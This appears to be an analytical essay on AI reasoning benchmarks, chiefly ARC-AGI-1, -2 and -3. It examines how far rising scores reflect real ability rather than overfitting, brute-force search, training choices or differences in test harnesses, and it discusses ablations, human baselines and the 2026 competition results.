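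An OpenAI system proved a result in Yang–Mills theory, which describes forces between fundamental particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version in November 2026. The written version is 1,147 pages long. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that another research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra also helped solve long-open problems.

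Memorised answers and faulty answer keys could not have produced these proofs, so at least part of the rise in mathematics scores reflected real ability. The proofs don't show how large that part was. A model that can prove a new theorem may still have memorised some benchmark answers, and research systems often have far more computing time than benchmark runs allow. Successes also get more publicity than failures. A list of open problems chosen in advance, with every attempt recorded, would give a success rate that auditors could compare across models.

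How widely mathematicians use AI is a less selective measure. Epoch AI has tracked AI's growing role in mathematics publications by looking at preprints that disclose its use. But some of the growth may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose that they use AI, and using it for a literature search does not show that it can prove theorems.

### Gains that are real but narrow

A benchmark may be sound even if a gain on it does not appear elsewhere. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else, and its results are not evidence of a flaw in Go. The auditor has to consider how closely the outside task matches the skill being tested. Epoch AI's office work requires judgment about what matters, which mathematics benchmarks are not meant to measure, so a weak result there is little reason to doubt a mathematics score.

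A gain can appear on one task but not on a similar one. Claude Fable 5.1 makes basic charts well enough that Epoch AI now partly automates that step of its work. But when Hong and colleagues asked the same model to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style and gave it many examples, it produced one cluttered with too much information. An auditor who had tried only the design task might have concluded that a high score on a chart-making benchmark did not reflect real ability.

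Studies of real work also take so long that the models they test may be out of date. The newest model in METR's merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and within three months of the study's publication Claude Mythos 5 had scored far higher on the same benchmark. Repeating the study would mean paying maintainers to review hundreds more patches. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of the gold patches, which shows that their decisions vary, so each new comparison would need its own human baseline.

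## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: what the high scores revealed

Developers scaled up their language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2024, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% for GPT-3 to 5% for GPT-4o. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 had solved three-quarters of the semi-private tasks. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months later, and the best scores on it rose from about 3% to over 90% in less than two years.

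### o3's score on ARC-AGI-1

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's results in two settings, which differed in how many samples (separate tries at a solution) the model produced for each task.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 57 million | 87.5% |
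| 400 public | 6 | 278,000 | 82.8% |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 24 million | 91.5% |

On the semi-private tasks, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the higher setting gave it more tries rather than longer ones. The higher setting used 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher.

ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates for the o3 preview more than once, because the preview had no public price. The post now lists $26 per task for the lower setting and $4,560 for the higher one, while the paper on ARC-AGI-2 lists $200 and $20,000. By either estimate, o3 cost more than the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

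Comparing o3's scores on seen and unseen tasks gives no clear sign of overfitting. The model scored higher on the public tasks by 7.1 points (1.5 standard errors) at the lower setting and by 4.0 points (1.1 standard errors) at the higher one. Both gaps are also under the 10-point limit ARC Prize used at the time.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, or about 300 puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training and did not use them in the test. But practice on them could have taught o3 the format and the kinds of rules that puzzle-writers like. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this practice, so it could not tell how much of the score depended on the training.

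In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public and confirmed that it was not the version ARC Prize had tested. At its medium setting, the released model scored 53% on the semi-private tasks, 23 points below the tested version but still ten times GPT-4o's score. The two versions may have differed in training, computing budget or both, so the gap does not measure the effect of either factor alone.

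ARC Prize called o3's result a genuine breakthrough, mainly because spending more on an older model could not have produced it. Chollet argued that an ordinary language model stores a vast number of small procedures and retrieves the one that best fits the prompt, so it fails when a task needs a procedure it has never seen. OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked, but Chollet speculated that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each a sort of program in ordinary language, while another model judged which were promising.

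The same post gives some reasons not to read too much into o3's score. By then, a large combination of small competition entries could solve 81% of the private tasks. Their makers had designed them for ARC puzzles, whereas o3 was a general model, so the two scores mean different things. But the combination shows that scoring above 80% did not require a new kind of model. Even at the higher setting, o3 failed about 9% of the public tasks, including some that people find easy.

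### The weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1

In their May 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues described the weaknesses of ARC-AGI-1. One was that brute-force search could solve many of its tasks. The 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by this method.

Another flaw was that four competitions used the same 100 private tasks and disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores. The 2024 competition alone received 17,789 entries, according to ARC Prize (2024), so the estimate may be low unless many entries failed to run.

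These disclosures can't explain o3's result, because ARC Prize tested o3 on the semi-private set, which it had created only that year. They cast more doubt on the competition scores, which rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The ARChitects, who won that year's prize, scored 53.5% on the reused private tasks and 56.0% on the semi-private ones. Tuning to the private tasks should have made the private score the higher of the two. But with 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, so the private score could still have been inflated by as much as 11 points.

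Data on human performance were also limited. Two people had tried the private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Outside researchers had tested larger groups on the public tasks, but with different participants, time limits and software. ARC Prize had no baseline of its own for the hidden tasks, and the public tasks seemed easier than the private ones.

Finally, able people could solve over 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks without much effort, so the benchmark could not distinguish between solvers above that level.

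ARC Prize published its criticisms of ARC-AGI-1 and began work on a successor before o3's high score, which mostly answers any suspicion that it moved the goalposts. Chollet and colleagues credit the list of weaknesses to their technical report on the 2024 competition, which ARC Prize published on 6 December, two weeks before the o3 result. They began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, according to their paper, or in 2022, according to the o3 post, and held their first session with human testers in November 2024. The dates do not show which of the weaknesses they knew about when they started, but the brute-force results came from the 2020 competition.

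### How ARC-AGI-2 differs

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues kept the grid format and changed almost everything else. To get better human data, they tested 407 people in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions of up to 34. Participants received $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. Of their 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, 62% succeeded, with a median time of 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance, which is some evidence that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge.

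ARC-AGI-2 includes only tasks that at least two people solved, at least in part, within two tries. The claim that people can solve 100% of the benchmark therefore refers to a panel of up to ten people per task, and only to tasks that passed this filter. Individual attempts at the final tasks succeeded 66% or 75% of the time, depending on the averaging method. A model that scores 70% is well below the panel but close to an average participant.

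To even out the difficulty, the team divided the tasks so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. The sets may still differ in difficulty. New tasks went mainly into the hidden sets, while tasks that had already been public stayed public, so the team was matching two different pools of tasks with a noisy measure of difficulty. The same kind of matching made the new ImageNet test set harder than its creators intended. Testing new people on the final sets would show whether the same thing happened here.

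Reviewers also compared all the tasks with one another and removed redundant ones, counting two tasks as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. This keeps the tasks varied and helps prevent overfitting, because a public task that nearly copied a hidden one would reveal the hidden task's rule.

To resist brute-force search, the new tasks use larger grids with more objects, and most combine several rules. Search becomes much slower when rules combine. With 100 possible operations, there are 100 programs of one step but 100 million of four. Chollet and colleagues describe several types of task:

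- In one, the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured objects outside it, and puts each into the hole of the same shape.
- Another requires placing objects one at a time, where each position depends on the one before.
- In a third, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side.
- Some tasks define their own symbols. For example, a coloured rectangle with two holes may mean that every shape with two holes should take that colour.

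The new private sets also ended the reuse of the old 100 tasks. During a competition, entrants now see only their scores on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize calculates the private scores once, after entries close, so entrants can't use them to tune their programs.

### What the fall to 3% shows

Systems that had done fairly well on ARC-AGI-1 solved almost none of the new tasks. Chollet and colleagues give these scores on the semi-private sets as of May 2025:

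| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects (2024 competition) | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| icecuber (2020 competition) | 17.0% | 1.6% |

The drop shows that what these systems had learned was not enough for puzzles that combine several rules. But the new tasks are also harder for people. Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks took people almost no time, whereas ARC-AGI-2 tasks took an average of 2.7 minutes. The drop therefore does not by itself show that the systems' ARC-AGI-1 scores came from overfitting or brute force.

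How much of o3's drop reflects a harder test depends on how much human performance fell too. In the scoring formula of Ho and colleagues, a harder benchmark with the same slope divides every solver's odds of success by the same number. The odds for o3 fell from about 1.1 to 1 on ARC-AGI-1 to 0.03 to 1 on ARC-AGI-2, a factor of 36. The two people who tested ARC-AGI-1 had odds of about 39 to 1, while participants in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions had odds of about 2 to 1, roughly 20 times lower. By this rough calculation, greater difficulty would account for most of o3's drop.

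But the two early testers were probably better at puzzles than the average participant. Before ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize expected a smart person to still score over 95% on it, which is odds of 19 to 1. If so, the odds for people only halved, and nearly all of o3's drop comes from something that is hard for AI in particular. Scores for the same people on both versions would settle this, but Chollet and colleagues do not report any.

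The drop is also weak evidence of which systems had overfitted most. A score of 3% is three or four tasks out of 120, and ARC Prize treats anything below 5% as noise. o3 had beaten o3-mini by 18 points on ARC-AGI-1, but they tied on ARC-AGI-2. Both scored too close to zero for a difference in ability to show, so the tie does not prove that o3's earlier lead was false.

The designers also chose types of task they knew were hard for AI systems, such as the ones with made-up symbols. This is a sensible way to build a demanding test, but it makes current systems look worse than a random selection of puzzles would.

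Newer models soon did better. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1, while Grok 4 scored about 16% on ARC-AGI-2 and about 68% on ARC-AGI-1. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task, according to ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq built a harness that has the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost from $0.81 to $31 per task.

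This rise suggests that the reasoning models' success on the first version was not due only to old puzzles and brute force. But these newer models could also have trained on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which had been online since March 2025.

### A small model and the wrong explanation

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* reports that HRM beat DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on benchmarks including ARC-AGI. HRM is called hierarchical because it has a slow module that guides a fast one, which does the detailed calculations. This design was inspired by the brain. An outer loop runs the two modules repeatedly to refine the answer.

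In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize tested HRM on the semi-private tasks and approximately reproduced the claimed results. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-1 score was surprisingly high for such a small model. It was well above Claude 3.7's 21.2%, though below the released o3's 53%.

ARC Prize then ran an ablation study, which removes or replaces parts of a system to see which ones affect the score. When it replaced the two-level design with an ordinary transformer (the standard architecture of language models) of similar size, the score hardly changed. The outer loop mattered much more, especially during training. So did augmentation, training on altered copies of each puzzle, such as rotated or recoloured ones. HRM's creators had used 1,000 copies, but about 300 were enough.

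Most of HRM's performance came from learning the particular tasks in the evaluation, and training on other tasks helped only a little. HRM trained on each task's solved examples, which any solver is allowed to learn from, and did not see the answer to the test input. But its reliance on this training means that HRM had not learned a general skill it could apply to a new puzzle without first training on that puzzle's examples.

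Later work supports the main finding. MIT's Poggio Lab reports that a version of HRM without the hierarchy did about as well on Sudoku as the original. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a plain small transformer that matched HRM and its successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks after 90 minutes of training on one graphics card.

The 7-million-parameter Tiny Recursive Model's score depends on the model being given the correct identifying number for each puzzle, according to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). This is what one would expect if the model stores something specific to each task. Having the model answer 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle and vote on the result added 10.75 points, whereas ARC Prize had found that altered copies made little difference at the answering stage for HRM, a related model.

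The hidden tasks confirmed that HRM's score was real, but the explanation for it was wrong. None of the checks described in earlier sections would have caught that error, because they test whether a model has an ability, not which part of the model provides it. An ablation is the right check when developers present a score as evidence for a particular design.

### Overfitting to the puzzle format

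Chollet and colleagues' main evidence for overfitting to the grid format is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted. In that code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. Other common schemes assign different colours to these numbers, such as the standard codes for coloured text in a computer terminal, where 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

The model had therefore almost certainly recognised the format. This is only weak evidence about its score, because the public tasks have been online since 2019 and much has been written about them, so a model trained on the web could learn the colours without getting better at the puzzles. ARC Prize calls it one bit of evidence and does not claim to know whether developers had deliberately trained on ARC material.

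Training on mass-produced puzzles could add to this kind of overfitting. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, used such puzzles heavily and trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples. But the win does not show how much the puzzles contributed, because the system also trained further on each test task's examples.

In a more direct test, Nguyen and Trinh (2026, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*) wrote a program that generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules. It accepted a puzzle only if the examples ruled out the most similar competing rules and none of 12 simple shortcut programs solved it. They then trained NVARC's released model further on different sets of puzzles and scored the resulting models on the semi-private tasks.

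Training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%. Adding the generated puzzles, or using them alone, brought no further improvement. Scores from identical runs of this system had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so even the 2.76-point gain from real tasks is modest.

This result shows that adding more puzzles is not enough by itself, but it doesn't rule out the mechanism. The generated puzzles looked different from ARC's. Only 10% of their examples had an output grid the same size as the input, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and their input grids had about twice as many cells. NVARC's model had also already trained on millions of other puzzles, so it may have had little left to learn from more. Puzzles more like the hidden tasks might have helped a model that had trained on fewer puzzles.

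Intended learning is also hard to distinguish from overfitting. ARC Prize designed the public training tasks to introduce every basic concept a solver needs, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object. Vakde also says that the training tasks cover every concept in the evaluation tasks. A system that learns these concepts from public puzzles and applies them to hidden ones is learning as intended, but its skill may not extend beyond coloured grids.

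Chollet and colleagues admit that they cannot measure how much this overfitting helps. The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a model, one without any ARC-related material in its training data, and compare their scores on the semi-private tasks. Only a developer could do this with a leading model, and the material would be hard to remove completely. The closest available evidence is the drop in GPT-5.2's scores when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols, but that drop doesn't capture any benefit from familiarity with the rules.

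### From 24% to 91% in a year

Leading commercial models are too large for ARC Prize's annual competition, which strictly limits computing power. Each entry runs on four modest graphics cards without internet access and has 12 hours to attempt 240 hidden tasks. In 2025, NVARC won with 24.03% on the private tasks, at $0.20 per task. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%. No team came near the 85% required for the Grand Prize.

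ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 2.6 points, so luck can explain little of a 67-point rise.

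The conditions exclude several other explanations. The hardware and time limit were the same as in 2025, so the winners did not simply use more computing power. Their programs could not look up answers online, and the private tasks had never gone to a commercial model's servers. ARC Prize also requires entrants to publish their code before they receive their private scores, which lets outsiders inspect the winning programs for hidden answers or other tricks.

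Papers by two other groups of entrants help explain where the gains came from. Both report scores on the semi-private tasks, and entrants see these scores on the public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22%. Nguyen and Trinh's best score was 56.67%, but they tested several models and recorded the effect of each change.

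| System | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's released model, average | 28.96% |
| NVARC's model with more training on real tasks and better scheduling, average | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, early version | 26.81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with a better answering procedure | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reduced to fit in memory, with a program checker | 56.67% |
| Frieder's coding agents, also with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 87.22% |

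Better open models explain part of the rise. NVARC's 2025 approach gained only about 4 points from extra training and scheduling. The two Qwen models are general reasoning models that anyone can download. Before any entrant had adapted Qwen3.8-27B, ARC Prize measured it at 42.36% on the semi-private tasks, well ahead of the 2025 winner, although it needed more time than the competition allows.

The entrants spent much of their effort getting these models to run within the limit. Nguyen and Trinh calculate that Qwen3.8-27B could write about 62,000 tokens per test input in 12 hours, close to the length of one o3 sample in 2024. They capped the length of the model's reasoning and gave every input one long attempt before giving any a second. They also fine-tuned the model on 1,036 of its own correct solutions, but attribute most of the gain to the new procedure. In effect, this work recovered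 the score the model could already reach with unlimited time.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had a different problem, which was memory. Each layer has 512 specialised parts, called experts, which all take up memory even though only a few are active for any one token. Nguyen and Trinh removed the experts that mattered least for these puzzles, leaving 296 per layer. Together with other savings, this gave the model 3.6 times as much room for its working notes, so it could attempt more puzzles at once.

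The other main part of the method is that the model, besides giving a direct answer, writes a short program that should turn each example input into its output. If the program reproduces all the examples, the system runs it on the test input and uses the result as its second attempt. Nguyen and Trinh found that answers from such programs were usually right, while answers the model gave because it had run out of tokens rarely were.

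Frieder took this further by having several agents work on each task separately. Each agent writes, runs and revises programs in its own workspace. A refiner then inspects their solutions and corrects the proposed grids. One of the submissions also used a model given extra training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts.

The system scored 31 points higher than Nguyen and Trinh's. It used a version of the same model under the same limits, so most of the difference must come from the surrounding software and the extra training. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible.

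Older brute-force search contributed little, but it is still of some use. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a search program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing per task. Icecuber, the 2020 winner, solved only 1.6% of the semi-private tasks.

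The new program uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide its search rather than just trying every combination, and its makers may have fitted it to the public tasks. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, 2.6 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh found for NVARC's released model alone. This difference could be due to chance.

In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that engineering would be enough to reach high accuracy on the grid puzzles, but that doing so efficiently would take new scientific ideas. The prediction about accuracy held up well, but the one about efficiency looks doubtful, because the 2026 winners passed 85% with the same hardware and time as the year before. If the two papers are typical, the winners did this mostly by combining better open models with known techniques.

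The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* had already argued that once a benchmark has prize money and marketing value, labs will work on it until they reach the target, and that the result is a specialised puzzle-solver. The methods in the two papers partly support this. Both systems rely on examples that let a program check its own rule before it answers, and most problems outside the benchmark don't come with such a check. However, the underlying Qwen models were not built for ARC puzzles, and one scored 42% without any adaptation.

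The private score can't show how general the skill is, because the private tasks have the same format as the public ones that entrants trained on. But the winning programs are open source and run offline, so outsiders can now test them in ways they could not test o3. They could replace the digits with symbols, write new puzzles with unfamiliar kinds of rules, or retrain the system without ARC material, and measure how far the score falls below 91.25%.

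## ARC-AGI-3: how the test setup changes the score

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the games) and 99.9% with another. The model and the games were the same both times, so the difference must come almost entirely from the harness.

### Games without instructions

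Each puzzle in the first two versions comes with solved examples. ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the solver in a turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 of these games, each with several levels. At every turn, the solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the solver acts, so quick reactions don't help. The solver has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

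The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. They rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity, and things that move with a purpose. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the solver has learned.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed on their first encounter. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore refers to a panel's combined results, as it does for ARC-AGI-2.

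### The action-efficiency score

ARC Prize scores models on how few actions they need compared with people. For each level, it ranks the people who finished by their number of actions and takes the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If that person used h actions and the model used a, the model's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Thinking and internal tool use don't count as actions. (The formula printed in the paper squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the text limits a level's score to 115%.)

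Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. A model that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. A model that takes 16 would score 156%, but the cap reduces this to 115%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human median, when finishing the level would score only about 4%. Because the ratio is squared, a system can't score well by trying everything.

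Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, which add up to 15. If a model scores 100% on the first three levels and 64% on the fourth but never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64)/15 = 57%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 or 67% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

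These rules make the headline scores harder to interpret. A score of 62.7% could come from a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matched the baseline in 63% of the games and scored zero in the rest. A model can also score 100% without matching people on every level. If it scores 115% on the first four levels of a game, it can take almost 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100% for the game.

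The baseline is also well above average human performance because it excludes everyone who failed the level. ARC Prize released data from 458 participants with *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the official gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

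### Safeguards against the earlier weaknesses

ARC Prize suspected that developers had overfitted to the earlier grid format by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For ARC-AGI-3, it therefore published only 25 games and held back 110, of which 55 are semi-private and 55 fully private. It designed the hidden games to be unlike the public ones, with mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

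The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. For example, if two games each needed 200 lines of code and one program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both, the games were probably too similar.

To make sure nobody could win by luck, ARC Prize ran programs that chose actions at random. Random play could not win any level within 50,000 steps, or any level after the tutorial within a million. ARC Prize ran another million random steps to find crashes and other bugs. It also mapped the states a player could reach and calculated the chance of winning at random, which it wanted to keep below 1 in 10,000. Random play has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of ls20, a public game, but the designers accept occasional lucky wins on tutorial levels.

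But random play is a weak baseline. In a 2025 trial competition with three hidden games, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions would change the picture and trying those. It explored more efficiently than a random player but did not work out the rules first. ARC Prize used the trial to guide the final design, and the square in the scoring formula gives this kind of search a much lower score.

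### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table gives ARC Prize's official scores on the semi-private games.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Around June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
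| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model and does not show the harness. Its GPT-6 score is the one from the Provider Adapter, so the other recent scores near 100% may come from adapters too and can't safely be compared with the July scores.

In September, many news outlets mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness.

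ARC-AGI-3 still separates smaller models from the leaders. In November, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles evidently doesn't transfer automatically to the games.

### What each harness lets a model keep

A model receives a new request for every move, and the harness determines what it can remember from earlier ones.

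The Standard harness is the same for every company. It gives the model its own previous replies, so the model can leave notes for itself alongside each action. But according to OpenAI, the official harness in use in July discarded the private reasoning that led to those notes. When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

Under that limit, the record holds at most about 42 pictures of the game, because each picture has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells and each cell takes at least one character. People need around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game. A model that took the same number of actions would lose access to its first moves before finishing that level, unless it had written down what it learned.

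The Provider Adapter uses the memory features a company builds into its service. It carries the model's private reasoning from one request to the next in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation gets long, a step called compaction replaces older material with a summary.

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

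| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, 62.7% from max and 99.9% from high. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use max effort and 60 points when both use medium. Each score comes from one run over 55 games, so a Standard score near 60% has a standard error of up to 6.5 points. Chance could explain the difference between max and high effort in the Standard harness, but not the gap between the harnesses.

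More thinking made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves and so fewer requests. Better memory also saved money. TNW reports that both harnesses solved the same 167 combinations of game and effort level, and that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on these and was about 3.66 times faster.

Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. This is puzzling if the adapter helps mainly by preserving private reasoning, since there should have been little to preserve. The gain may have come from compaction, or Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies. It may also have been so good at these games that it needed little reasoning once it had a record of what had happened.

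### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI had argued for better memory in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score surprised the company because Sol had already finished the game Pokémon FireRed, so its researchers read through Sol's attempts at the benchmark. They found that the model thought for a long time before each move but made little progress, because it had to work out the game again every turn.

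They then ran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction, two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. It reasoned less before each move and followed its plans more consistently.

Because the experiment is small, the standard error of the 25-point gain could be as large as 12 points if the two runs were independent, although playing the same games both times should reduce it. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Its version also measured the memory limit in tokens, while the official harness used characters, but OpenAI considers the two nearly equivalent for these grids.

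Astra's results in September confirmed that memory matters a great deal, but also showed that it was not Sol's only problem. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol in the Standard harness, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The harness might have accounted for more or less than 37 points if ARC Prize had moved Sol to the adapter first. Sol's semi-private score with the adapter would show how many points that switch adds for Sol.

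### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize wants to know how well a general model handles a task it has not prepared for. Its paper compares the model to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time. Giving every model the same instructions and a minimal harness prevents developers from building knowledge of the benchmark into the software, and makes the models' weaknesses easier to see. In ARC Prize's view, a future general intelligence wouldn't need outside help to approach a new task.

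ARC Prize had good evidence for this concern. A team at Duke University built a harness while looking at a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

OpenAI argues that nobody tests a model in isolation, because every harness involves choices about memory and prompts. Its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and they keep it in ChatGPT and in the coding tool Codex, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that customers rarely encounter. The two settings add no information about ARC-AGI-3, and any developer can turn them on.

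François Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered it fair to use general settings available to all customers. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but found this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses separately.

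The human baseline strengthens OpenAI's argument. People remember their earlier thoughts as they play, so a model whose reasoning is erased by the harness isn't tested under the same conditions. It could score low because it understood the game and then forgot what it had learned. But choosing what to write down is also a useful skill, and Astra's notes helped it a lot in the Standard harness.

Testing all models with a common harness may not make the comparison fair either. Part of the July dispute was whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, some of the gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the difference in interfaces.

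The Provider Adapter has the opposite weakness. It shows what a customer can get from the product, but outsiders can't read the reasoning it carries forward or tell how the company's service manages it. ARC Prize publishes replays of every move, so an auditor can see what the model did but not all the information it kept. When two companies' adapters produce different scores, the auditor can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the memory system.

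An intermediate test would help separate memory from reasoning. The auditor could give every model the full record of the game and unlimited space for plain-text notes, while still discarding private reasoning. If Astra then scored close to 99.9%, the Standard harness had mainly been measuring lost memory. Running the adapter with one feature switched off at a time would show which feature matters.

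### Custom harnesses and the public games

In August NVIDIA reported a score of 100% with Claude Opus 5. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch article, describes a custom harness with a supervisor and managed memory, and compares the result with the model's score of 30%. But NVIDIA's score is from the 25 public games and the 30% is from the 55 semi-private ones, so the two scores differ in both the harness and the games used.

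A more basic problem with scores on the public games is that anyone can study the games before building a harness. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. ARC Prize therefore never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the public games show how much the harness can matter when the model and the games stay the same:

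| Harness | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Schema, a custom harness | 95.35% |

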